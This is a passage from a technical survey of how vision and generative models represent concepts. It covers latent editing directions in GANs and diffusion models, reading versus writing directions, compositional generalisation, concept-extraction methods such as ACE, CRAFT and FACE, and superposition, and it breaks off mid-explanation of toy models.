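Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, looked for directions in the codes of face generators with a method called InterFaceGAN. They generated 500,000 faces, and a separate classifier scored each one for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they took the faces with the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest scores, and used 70% of them to fit a linear boundary between the high-scoring and low-scoring codes. They then edited a face by changing its code z to z + αn, where n is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary and α sets the strength of the edit.

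In the PGGAN generator, the boundaries correctly classified 95.6 to 100% of the clear-cut faces held out from training, but only 75.3 to 90.3% of the 480,000 other faces. The drop may be partly because some faces are hard to label, such as those of middle-aged people. The edits worked for all five attributes, and moving along the pose direction turned the head smoothly even though the training faces were labelled only as left or right. But when the code moved too far from the boundary, the face no longer looked like the same person.

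Some attributes also changed together. Making a face older tended to make it more male, and adding glasses changed both age and gender. The directions overlapped, as the cosines below show (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical).

| Attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
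| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Pose and smile | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The close match between the columns suggests that the overlaps reflect the faces the generator produces. Those faces resemble its training photos, in which older men wear glasses more often. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, reports similar correlations in the real photos.

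To change age without changing gender, Shen and colleagues subtracted the part of the age direction that lies along the gender direction:

n_new = n_age − (n_age · n_gender) n_gender.

Moving one unit along the original age direction raises the reading for gender by 0.49, but moving along the corrected age direction, n_new, leaves it unchanged because n_new is perpendicular to the gender direction, n_gender. This correction worked in PGGAN, including for changing glasses while holding both age and gender fixed.

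StyleGAN, a later generator, first converts its random code z into a second code, w, and builds the picture from w. The correction also separated age from glasses in z, but it failed in w. The age and eyeglasses directions in w were already almost perpendicular, which left almost nothing to subtract, yet making a face older still added glasses. Perpendicular directions can therefore still mix concepts. Shen and colleagues concluded that the generator had learned an age direction that included glasses.

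The extended study also edited 2,000 generated faces and scored them again. In PGGAN, adding glasses raised the age score a lot, while raising age barely affected the score for glasses. The cosine between two directions is the same whichever is taken first, so it can't reveal this difference. The difference may arise because the two scores respond to changes in the code at different rates.

Finding directions that produce good edits doesn't always require labels. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) sampled many of StyleGAN's codes w and computed their principal components. They then moved along each component and named it by looking at how the pictures changed. In all the generators they studied, large changes in layout and viewpoint appeared only in the first 20 components. When they fixed the first eight components for a picture of a cat and randomised the other 504,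 the pose stayed roughly the same while the cat's appearance changed. Fixing eight random directions had no such effect, so the components reflect something about how the generator organises its pictures.

These directions also mixed concepts. One of the first components for faces changed both head rotation and gender. StyleGAN feeds w into every layer, so Härkönen and colleagues could apply the change to only the first three layers, which left a fairly pure rotation. Other edits still mixed concepts. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, probably because advertisements show sports cars that way, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Some edits had little effect on certain images. For example, the edit that added wrinkles made adults look older but had almost no effect on children.

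Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) confirmed in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled. They got less entangled edits by replacing principal component analysis with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose coordinates are statistically independent.

### The h-space of diffusion models

Diffusion models generate a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little at each step, usually with a U-Net, a network that compresses its input to a small grid and then expands it again. In 2022 Kwon, Jeong and Uh found that they could edit the picture by shifting the activations in certain directions at the U-Net's narrowest point, which they called h-space. These activations are embeddings of a partly denoised image, so they are more like an image classifier's embeddings than a GAN's input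 code is.

Each step combines two quantities that the U-Net's output determines: P, an estimate of the finished picture, and D, a term that carries over part of the estimated noise. The method changes the activations h to h̃ for P only. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) gives the edited step from time t to t − 1 as

x_(t−1) = √ᾱ_(t−1) · P_t(h̃_t) + D_t(h_t),

where x is the noisy picture and ᾱ comes from the fixed schedule of noise levels. The edit applies only to the early steps, when the model settles the picture's general content. Later steps use the original activations for both terms, and the last ones add a little fresh noise.

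To edit a real photo, the method first runs the generation process backwards to find noise that would produce the photo, then generates it again with the changed activations (*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, 2023). *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that adding the difference between two h-space embeddings can add a smile, much like arithmetic with word vectors. It also notes that h-space determines most of a picture's high-level content, but not everything in the picture. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) found that h-space embeddings of different artists' styles stay in separate clusters as noise increases, which supports using the same kind of direction across many steps.

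Edits are stronger evidence than probe scores because they show that changing the direction changes the output. However, this evidence is only about generators. A classifier does not have to keep all the information needed to draw a face, and might organise the same attributes differently.

### Reading a concept and writing it

The side effects of these edits have another possible cause besides correlations in the training photos. The direction that best reads a concept from an embedding can differ from the direction along which the network writes it. Suppose a network computes

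x = s(1,0) + n(1,1) = (s + n, n),

where s is the strength of the concept and n is the strength of something irrelevant, such as the background. The network writes s along (1,0), because raising s by 1 adds (1,0) to the embedding. But reading along (1,0) gives s + n, which includes the background. Reading along (1,−1) gives (s + n) − n = s, as desired. A classifier trained on images with many different backgrounds will therefore find (1,−1), the only direction (apart from its length and sign) that ignores n.

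Using this reading direction to edit the concept also changes the background. Adding (1,−1) to x gives (s + n + 1, n − 1), which is the embedding of an image whose concept has strength s + 2 and whose background has strength n − 1.

The same problem affects TCAV, which takes the derivative along a classifier's reading direction. Suppose the class score equals n and doesn't depend on the concept. Its gradient is (0,1), so the sensitivity along (1,−1) is negative for every image, and the TCAV score is 0. Refitting the vector would give the same result, so it would pass the significance test. The derivative along the writing direction (1,0) is 0, which is correct.

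Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call the two kinds of direction "decoding" and "encoding" directions, and note that many studies use one where they need the other. As one remedy, they describe the Pattern-CAV of Pahde and colleagues (2024), which estimates the writing direction by subtracting the average embedding of images without the concept from the average of images with it. In the example, this gives a multiple of (1,0) if both groups have the same average background. If s is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for those without, but the background n is also 0.5 higher on average in images with the concept, the result is (1.5, 0.5), which again mixes concept and background.

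InterFaceGAN's correction can be understood in the same way. The reading direction for n is (0,1), since the second coordinate equals n. Subtracting the part of (1,−1) that lies along (0,1) leaves (1,0), the direction along which the network writes s. The correction requires knowing that n exists and having labels for it.

### Why generalisation might require perpendicular directions

Reading and writing directions coincide if the network writes its factors along perpendicular directions. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that a network must do this under certain conditions. The paper studies compositional generalisation, the ability to recognise familiar concepts in combinations absent from training. For example, a model trained on pictures of cats lying on people should still recognise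 the cat and the person in a picture of a person lying on a cat.

Their theorem concerns k concepts with two values each, such as red or blue and circle or square. There are 2^k combinations, and each has one embedding, which an already trained encoder supplies. For every concept, gradient descent trains a linear classifier with the usual logistic loss on some of the combinations. The theorem makes three assumptions:

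- The classifiers have a region of the space for every combination of values (divisibility).
- After training on any permitted set of combinations, they classify every concept correctly in all 2^k combinations (transferability).
- Training on a different permitted set gives exactly the same probabilities for every input (stability).

The permitted sets can be all those with 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half the total. Or they can be much smaller sets of k + 1, made up of one combination and its k neighbours, each of which differs from it in a single concept. The proof is easiest to follow with these smaller sets:

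1. When a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on this loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin, the one as far as possible from the nearest examples. Earlier work by Soudry and colleagues had established this.
2. In each small set, only one example has the minority value of a given concept i, so that example must lie on the edge of the margin. Stability means that every permitted set gives the same classifier. Every combination is the lone example in one of these sets, so all 2^k embeddings lie exactly on an edge. The reading for concept i is therefore +1 or −1, whatever the other concepts are.
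3. The classifier's weight vector w_i is parallel to the shortest line from the lone example to the others and their weighted averages. Comparing two neighbouring sets shows that this line must end at the combination that differs only in concept i. Changing concept i therefore always moves the embedding by the same vector, up to sign, and each embedding is a sum of one vector per concept.
4. Changing another concept j doesn't affect the reading for i, so w_i must be perpendicular to the change for j. That change is parallel to w_j, which makes w_i and w_j perpendicular.

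In this geometry, the network writes concept i along w_i, the same vector we use to read it. The two-neuron table has this structure, with colour along (1,1) and shape along (1,−1).

In the background example, every embedding is a sum of one vector per factor, but the vectors aren't perpendicular, so a classifier's success depends on which combinations are in its training set. The factors s and n are each 0 or 1. If a classifier for s is trained on every combination except s = 1 with n = 0, the closest embeddings with different values of s are (1,1) and (2,1), so the boundary with the widest margin is where the first coordinate equals 1.5. The missing combination has the embedding (1,0), which is on the wrong side. If the missing combination is instead s = 1 with n = 1, the classifier uses the direction (1,−1) and classifies all four combinations correctly.

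Uselis and colleagues also proved the converse, that this geometry is enough for such generalisation in the same binary setting. A separate result shows that linear classifiers need at least k dimensions to distinguish every combination of k concepts, however many values each concept has. This is in tension with superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. The two could be compatible if superposed features don't occur in every possible combination, because the theorem assumes that every combination occurs.

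The stability assumption is very strong, because real classifiers trained on different data rarely give identical probabilities. Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. The theorem also assumes that only the classifiers are retrained, while in practice developers train the encoder once on a single dataset. The theorem is best understood as describing what perfect and stable generalisation with linear classifiers would require. A network that generalises fairly well, or only with nonlinear classifiers, could have a different geometry.

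### How closely real vision models fit

Uselis and colleagues compared this ideal with pretrained models from the DINO family and from CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions. They used image collections with known factors, such as dSprites, in which simple shapes vary in colour, size, orientation and position. To estimate the vector for a value such as "red", they averaged the embeddings of all red images. They then measured how much of the variation among embeddings a sum of these vectors could explain:

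R² = 1 − (squared error of the sums) / (squared distance of the embeddings from their mean).

An R² of 1 would mean a perfect fit. The models reached about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, and each model beat the baseline on every dataset. Before calculating R², Uselis and colleagues kept only the part of the embedding that their probes used and rescaled it so that a few directions would not dominate. So even within the part relevant to the labelled concepts, addition explained only about half the variation.

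The models came closer to having perpendicular directions for different concepts. The average cosine between changes in different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with about 0.53 to 0.55 for changes within the same concept. In an untrained network, the average between different concepts was 0.32, so training seems to move their directions further apart. Some concepts needed more than one direction, though. Concepts with an order, such as size, usually needed at most four dimensions and often at most two, while unordered categories needed more.

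Uselis and colleagues also trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. Models with a higher R², meaning more additive embeddings, were more accurate on all three main datasets. One would expect this from the theorem, but it is a correlation among existing models, and a generally better model might improve on both measures for other reasons. A direct test would make a model's embeddings more additive without otherwise improving it, then check whether it handles new combinations better.

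In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) cite work by Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) that found a single vector is usually a good approximation of a concept. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues also warn that the approximation can fail when a concept's examples are scattered across the embedding space or overlap with those of other concepts.

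### The limits of labels

The main objection to this approach is that it can find only concepts that researchers think to label. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that a researcher has to guess a concept and collect examples of it before checking whether the network represents it. If the eye-disease network had relied on a mark left by a particular camera, testing for the signs that doctors know about would not have revealed this. The tests by Uselis and colleagues have the same limitation, because they measure how well the embeddings fit factors the dataset makers chose.

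This is an advantage for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier responds to gender can use TCAV to test for that without cataloguing everything else in the network.

Missing labels can also distort the concepts that people do ask about. When Shen and colleagues added glasses while holding age and gender fixed, the hair in one picture blended into the background. They suggested adding a background classifier to hold the background fixed too. They could do this because the fault was visible in the picture. In a classifier's embedding, a direction named "glasses" could include an unlabelled factor without anyone noticing. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore search for pairs of reading and writing directions without labels, and leave people to name the concepts afterwards.

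## The view that a layer is a sum of a few visual parts

Researchers who don't want to guess a network's concepts in advance can cut images into pieces, embed the pieces and look for recurring patterns. Several methods do this without labels. Most describe an embedding as a sum of a few shared vectors, and researchers hope that each vector stands for a visual part such as a wheel, fur or grass. They typically look for a few dozen concepts in one class of image.

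### Clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, an early method of this kind. ACE starts with a trained classifier and 50 pictures of one class, such as police vans. It divides each picture into 15 regions of similar pixels, then repeats this with 50 and 80 regions, so the pieces range from textures to whole objects. It resizes each piece to the classifier's input size, pads it with grey, and records its embedding in a late layer.

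ACE then groups the pieces with k-means clustering, which places 25 centres in the embedding space. The algorithm alternates between assigning each piece to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its pieces. ACE keeps the 40 pieces closest to each centre and drops clusters that come from only one or a few pictures, such as the grass behind a single van. The remaining clusters are the concepts, which ACE ranks by their TCAV scores.

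Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes in Inception-V3, an image classifier. Thirty people picked the odd one out among six images, correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled. Because the task was easy, these results show that the clusters were coherent but not that they were better than the labelled concepts. People agreed less about what to call the clusters, with an average of 56% using the most common word or a synonym.

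Some of the concepts revealed what the network relied on. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48 of them.

They also pasted pieces from each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture. In 20 of the 100 classes, the network still recognised the class in more than 80% of these pictures. For those classes, the right parts were usually enough, however they were arranged. This fits the view that the network treats an image roughly as a sum of parts, though the arrangement may matter more in other classes.

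Clustering assigns each piece to exactly one concept, so it doesn't describe a piece as a sum of concepts. A piece that shows a wheel on grass has to go in the wheel cluster, the grass cluster or a cluster of its own. ACE can also split what people would consider one concept. It found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network distinguishes them or the clustering should have merged them.

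### A factorisation by hand

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows a piece to contain several concepts, each with its own weight, but no negative numbers in the weights or the parts. Suppose a layer has three neurons and there are two parts: a wheel, (1,0,1), and grass, (0,2,1). They rebuild four crops exactly:

| Crop | Weight of wheel | Weight of grass | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | (1,0,1) |
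| Grass | 0 | 1 | (0,2,1) |
| Wheel on grass | 1 | 1 | (1,2,2) |
| Prominent wheel | 2 | 0 | (2,0,2) |

The third neuron responds to both wheels and grass, so it is polysemantic, but the factorisation still separates the two.

In practice, researchers know only the last column and have to find the parts and weights. They usually start by guessing the parts and computing the best non-negative weights for them. Then they hold those weights fixed, compute the best parts, and alternate between the two computations until the error stops falling. Each computation is easy, but the result may not be the best possible factorisation, which is very hard to find in general.

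K-means with two clusters does worse on the same crops. It groups the two wheels together and puts the wheel on grass with the grass. It then rebuilds both crops in the second group as their average, (0.5, 2, 1.5), which is grass plus half a wheel.

Principal components instead describe how each crop differs from the average, (1, 1, 1.5). The first component, approximately (0.54, −0.83, 0.13), adds wheel and removes grass, so it is a contrast between the two parts and matches neither. The second, about (0.51, 0.44, 0.73), increases all three values. Together they rebuild the crops exactly, but with only the first component, the crop with the prominent wheel becomes about (1.78, −0.19, 1.68). The layer cannot produce −0.19 if it sets negative responses to zero.

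Forbidding negative numbers tends to produce parts because the vectors can then only be added. A vector that combines wheel and grass cannot be used to rebuild a wheel alone, since no other vector can remove the grass. Principal component analysis can use such a vector because another component can cancel the grass.

This tendency does not always hold. If the only crops were (1,2,2) and (2,2,3), which both contain wheel and grass, the factorisation could use the two crops themselves as the parts and still reconstruct them exactly. With the full set of crops, it separates wheel from grass because some crops show only one of them.

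### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, built a full method around this factorisation. It starts from pictures that the network assigns to a class, whether or not the network is right, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. CRAFT takes crops from these pictures, enlarges them to the normal input size, and embeds them. For n crops and p neurons, the embeddings form a table A with n rows and p columns. CRAFT then looks for non-negative tables U and W that minimise

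½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²,

the sum of squared errors divided by two. Each column of W is a part, and each row of U holds one crop's weights. Fel and colleagues used 25 parts in all their experiments. To describe a new picture, CRAFT keeps the parts fixed and solves only for the weights.

A part can still mix several concepts, because classifiers tend to move pictures of the same class closer together in later layers, and concepts that an earlier layer kept apart may merge. If a part is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which that part has the most weight, embeds them at an earlier layer and factorises again to get sub-concepts.

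To rank the parts, CRAFT multiplies their weights by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the embedding, and passes it through the rest of the network. A part's total Sobol index is

Sᵢ = (average variance of the output when only part i varies) / (total variance of the output).

Suppose the class score is 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random multipliers for two parts. The first part contributes nine times as much variance as the second, so their Sobol indices are 0.9 and 0.1. TCAV would give both parts a score of 1, because raising either one raises the class score. Sobol indices also count a part's interactions with other parts. When Fel and colleagues removed parts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking.

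The last step makes a heatmap of where a part appears in a picture. This requires knowing how the part's weight changes when a pixel changes, but the weight comes from an optimisation, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. CRAFT instead differentiates the conditions that the best solution must satisfy, which is called implicit differentiation. In one example, a network had classified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The heatmaps highlighted what seemed to be dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear to shovel snow.

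### How much CRAFT helps people

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people predict what a network will do. Participants studied pictures with the network's answers and explanations of those answers, then predicted its answers for new pictures without explanations. The score is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

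| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best saliency method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped a lot with the first task, where people had to discover the network's bias. On the leaf task, it was only very slightly better than saliency maps. No method helped on the fox task, where people had to understand complicated errors, and those who saw CRAFT's concepts did worse than those who saw no explanations. A concept can therefore look sensible without helping people understand the network's mistakes.

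A separate experiment tested coherence by showing participants five crops from one class and asking them to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Machine-learning experts found it 70% of the time and non-experts 61%, compared with 20% by guessing. For sub-concepts the figures rose to 75% and 67%, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the non-experts. About three quarters of the time, participants also thought that a crop fitted its sub-concept better than the larger concept.

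These scores are far below ACE's 99%, but the gap doesn't show that CRAFT's concepts are less coherent. In CRAFT's test, the odd crop always came from the same class as the others, which makes the task hard, and the two studies used different networks and pictures.

### One objective for several methods

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that these methods all solve versions of one problem. Each looks for a table of weights U and a dictionary V that minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖². They differ in what they allow:

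- K-means gives each image piece a weight of 1 for one dictionary entry and 0 for all the others.
- Principal component analysis requires the entries to be perpendicular, with length 1.
- NMF forbids negative numbers in both tables.
- Sparse autoencoders compute the weights with a small network and allow only a few of them to be non-zero.

The constraints explain many of the differences between the results. For example, principal components follow variation, so they can miss a dog's head when studying dogs if nearly every picture contains one. Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on the last layer before the output, using ten classes with 16,000 images each. These are the results for ResNet-50:

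| Measure | Principal components | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of weights equal to zero | 0 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Change in concepts between data subsets (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance of rebuilt embeddings from real ones (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

NMF comes close to principal components in accuracy, and its concepts change much less when the data change. Fel and colleagues reasonably call it the best compromise. But none of these measures tests whether a part corresponds to anything the network processes as a unit, so NMF could score best on all of them and still divide the layer incorrectly.

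*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends this account to concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict a set of labelled concepts and then use them to choose a class. Because their concept weights are also non-negative, the paper describes both kinds of method with a cone, the set of all embeddings that are sums of the concept vectors with non-negative weights.

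Fel and colleagues also treated the ranking of concepts as a general problem. A concept may be needed to rebuild an embedding without mattering to the class, as grass might be in photos of St Bernards. In the last layer before the output, the problem has a simple solution. The class score there is a·w + b, where a is the embedding and w and b are fixed. Replacing a with the sum of its concepts, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …, turns the score into

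u₁(v₁·w) + u₂(v₂·w) + … + b.

Each concept then contributes to the score independently of the others. Removing concepts in order of contribution, largest first, lowers the score as fast as possible. Fel and colleagues proved that four standard importance methods all rank the concepts in this order.

Researchers can calculate these contributions for each picture separately, which helps to explain errors. For lemons, peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures. When the main concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network classified only 40% of pictures correctly. It mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape.

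### Singular vectors, refined by clustering

Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, combined two of these approaches. They first used singular value decomposition, which is closely related to principal component analysis and also gives perpendicular directions. Unlike ACE and CRAFT, they applied it to embeddings of whole images from all classes together. For each class, they then multiplied an image's coordinate along each direction by the sensitivity of the class score to that direction, and ranked a direction highly if this product was unusually large for the class.

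The top direction for police vans responded to vehicle parts and to the chests of dogs. To separate such mixtures, Graziani and colleagues clustered the images with the highest coordinates along a direction and used the average embedding of each cluster as a new concept vector. This method drops the requirement that the vectors be perpendicular.

Most of the singular vectors in one layer produced a single cluster, while many of its neurons produced two or more. This suggests that the singular vectors were less mixed than the neurons, although the number of clusters depends on a distance threshold the researcher sets.

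Thirty people picked the odd image out of five with 88% accuracy. To test whether the network's accuracy depended on the concepts, Graziani and colleagues set the weights most closely tied to each class's top five concepts to zero. Accuracy on new images fell from 76.2% to 67.6%, but only to 73.4% when they zeroed random weights instead. The concepts therefore contributed to the network's accuracy, but it still worked fairly well without them. This test is more reliable than covering parts of the picture, because the covering itself could cause errors.

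*Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) looked for bad training images by flagging those with unusually high or low coordinates along the concept directions. One flagged image contained both a shovel and a lawn mower, so two labels were correct. In others, the network confused a blurry safety pin with a can opener and a close-up of ants on wood with a cliff.

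These examples are convincing, but the method is a weak filter. It flagged 23% of a sample of training images. The network's accuracy was 90% on those images, 93% on the rest, and 92% on images flagged using random directions. On 1,000 validation images the gap was slightly larger, with 73% accuracy on flagged images and 78% on the others. Someone looking for labelling errors would have to check almost a quarter of the collection, and the network classifies most of those images correctly.

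### Linking concepts across layers

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis) extended clustering to several layers and measured how concepts in one layer contribute to those in the next. It divides pictures into regions by grouping positions with similar embeddings in the layer under study, whereas ACE divides them by their pixels. It starts at the last layer and works back towards the input, splitting each region into smaller ones at each earlier layer. It then embeds the regions and clusters them separately at every layer.

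Kowal and colleagues adapted TCAV to measure how strongly a concept in one layer is linked to a concept in a later layer. They take examples of the later concept and move their embeddings at the earlier layer slightly towards the earlier concept. The strength of the link is the share of examples for which this moves the embedding at the later layer closer to the centre of the later concept's cluster. In one network that recognises tow trucks, "wheel" and "asphalt" in one layer both contributed to "wheel on the road" in the next.

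Kowal and colleagues checked the concepts in 50 classes by weakening one randomly chosen concept at each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they weakened random directions. Concepts with stronger paths to a class also tended to produce higher scores for it.

In the three networks in which they analysed every layer, the number of concepts per class peaked at about 20, roughly a third of the way through the network, then fell to about two in the last layer, usually the object and its background. This fits CRAFT's reason for returning to earlier layers when a concept is unclear. The links can also help trace errors. When a network mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw, pieces showing the folding hood already matched rickshaw concepts in the second of the four layers studied, while the wheel and handlebars still matched tricycle concepts.

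### Finding directions without rebuilding everything

Doumanoglou and colleagues question the goal of reconstruction. An embedding may contain noise and unimportant details, and a method designed to reconstruct all of it will use part of its dictionary to represent them. NMF also gives no simple direction for reading a part from a new embedding, because it has to solve for the weights each time.

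Their own method learns reading and writing directions in pairs. It starts with a set of detectors, each of which calculates

y = σ(w·x − b)

for the embedding x of an image patch, where w is the reading direction, b is a threshold, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Training encourages each patch to activate only a few detectors, on the assumption that a patch usually shows few of all the possible concepts.

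The method then estimates each writing direction from how embeddings vary with the detector's reading z = w·x:

writing direction = cov(x, z) / var(z).

In the earlier example where x = (s + n, n), the reading direction (1,−1) gives z = s. If the concept s and the background n vary independently, the formula gives (1,0), the correct writing direction. Concepts in real images often aren't independent, since a patch that shows a car is less likely to show a tree. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore use only patches in which the detector finds the concept, which removes some of this dependence.

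A final step connects the directions to the network's decisions. It moves the embeddings to a point where every detector's output is inconclusive, and training rewards directions for which the network's class prediction is then also inconclusive. This step doesn't require knowing which concepts matter to which class, but it assumes that a network with no clear evidence for any concept should have no preferred class, which would be false for a network with a strong default answer.

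On synthetic data with known directions, the method recovered the correct pairs where earlier methods failed. On real networks, the new step improved interpretability scores in three of four cases, by up to 22.56% over an older technique by the same group. These scores, like those of Network Dissection, count only matches with labelled concepts.

### Requiring the network to give the same answer

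A small error in a rebuilt embedding can cause a large change in the output if the error lies in a direction the classifier is sensitive to. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) showed in *FACE* that this happens in practice. They took images that ResNet-34 classified correctly, replaced the embeddings with CRAFT's reconstructions, and ran the rest of the network. Accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%, so the parts can hardly be a complete explanation of how the network recognised trains.

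FACE adds a penalty for such changes. It minimises

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p‖q),

where p holds the network's class probabilities for the original embeddings and q those for the rebuilt ones. KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets how much this agreement counts compared with accurate reconstruction.

Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with CRAFT and with ICE, an earlier method based on NMF. These are the averages for ResNet-34 on ImageNet:

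| Measure | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| Effect of removing top concepts (higher is better) | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |

ICE rebuilt the embeddings most accurately but preserved the predictions worst, so reconstruction error is a poor measure of faithfulness. FACE improved on CRAFT's KL divergence only slightly here, but by much more on another network, MobileNetV2 (0.221 compared with 0.400). The KL divergence also limits how far the class probabilities can move, but the limit is loose. At a divergence of 0.220, the absolute changes across all classes could add up to 0.66.

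The new penalty can change which concept seems most important. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the fur on the body first. Bhusal and colleagues argue that FACE is closer to what the network uses, and the removal test supports this claim. But FACE trains its parts to preserve the network's predictions, which gives it an advantage in tests based on those predictions. Bhusal and colleagues also did not test whether people can understand the resulting concepts.

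### Choices that shape the parts

All these methods leave important choices to the researcher, starting with the number of concepts. ACE, CRAFT and FACE all start with 25 per class. Bhusal and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 and found that faithfulness improved little beyond 25. That is a good practical reason to use 25, but it doesn't show how many concepts the layer contains. Kowal and colleagues found about two per class in the last layer, after discarding noisy clusters. In the worked example, adding (1,2,2) as a third part would make "wheel on grass" a separate concept, and the reconstruction would be just as exact.

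ACE, CRAFT and FACE study one class at a time, so they list a wheel found in police vans and a wheel found in tow trucks separately, even if the network uses the same direction for both. With 25 parts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the combined dictionary would have 25,000 entries, compared with 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's last layer. Someone would have to compare the entries to find out how many are duplicates. Analysing all classes together, as Graziani and colleagues did, avoids this problem but makes one direction more likely to mix vans with dogs.

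Cutting up images can also change how the network represents their contents. A jersey on a grey background may have a different embedding from the same jersey on a basketball court, and the grey itself may affect the embedding. CRAFT avoids the grey by using rectangular crops, which many networks are trained on. But a crop removes surroundings that might help the network distinguish a lemon from a yellow ball. Kowal and colleagues remove the surroundings deliberately, because otherwise the embedding of one region could include information from another. This makes concepts easier to locate, but it can hide concepts that depend on context.

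NMF also requires embeddings without negative numbers. Convolutional networks that set negative responses to zero meet this requirement, but the patch tokens of a vision transformer generally don't. Bhusal and colleagues note that FACE can't be applied to transformers without changes.

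## The view that a layer holds thousands of sparse concepts

The factorisation methods usually describe one class of image with a few dozen parts. A general image encoder handles every kind of image, so it probably needs far more concepts, yet each of its patch tokens may contain only 768 numbers. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders think a layer can represent many thousands of concepts with so few numbers because each patch shows only a few of the concepts. They look for the concepts in one dictionary that covers every class.

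### Superposition stated precisely

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, define the hypothesis with a formula and three conditions. An embedding a with d numbers is a weighted sum of c dictionary entries,

a = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_cD_c,

where every D is a vector of length 1 and:

- There are far more entries than numbers in the embedding (c ≫ d).
- Any two entries are almost perpendicular, so the size of their cosine is at most a small number ε.
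- At most k of the weights z differ from zero, where k is much smaller than c.

They call this the linear representation hypothesis. It is stricter than the version introduced earlier, which included none of these three conditions.

A space with d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular vectors. If the vectors may overlap slightly, with cosines up to some small ε, the possible number grows exponentially with dε². Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, and even among 32,000 of them, the pair that overlaps most has a cosine of only about 0.2.

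These overlaps cause errors when we read a concept. Multiplying the embedding by one entry gives that entry's weight plus a small contribution from every other active entry. If eight others are active, each with a weight of 1, their contributions partly cancel and leave a typical error of about 0.1. If all 32,000 were active, the error would be about 6.5, far larger than the weight itself. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once.

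### How a small network learns superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether ordinary training produces this arrangement. They trained very small networks on artificial data, so they knew the true features. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

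h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more important features counting for more.

The smallest case has two features and a single number to store them in. The network can store their difference, h = x₁ − x₂, and read the first feature from h and the second from −h:

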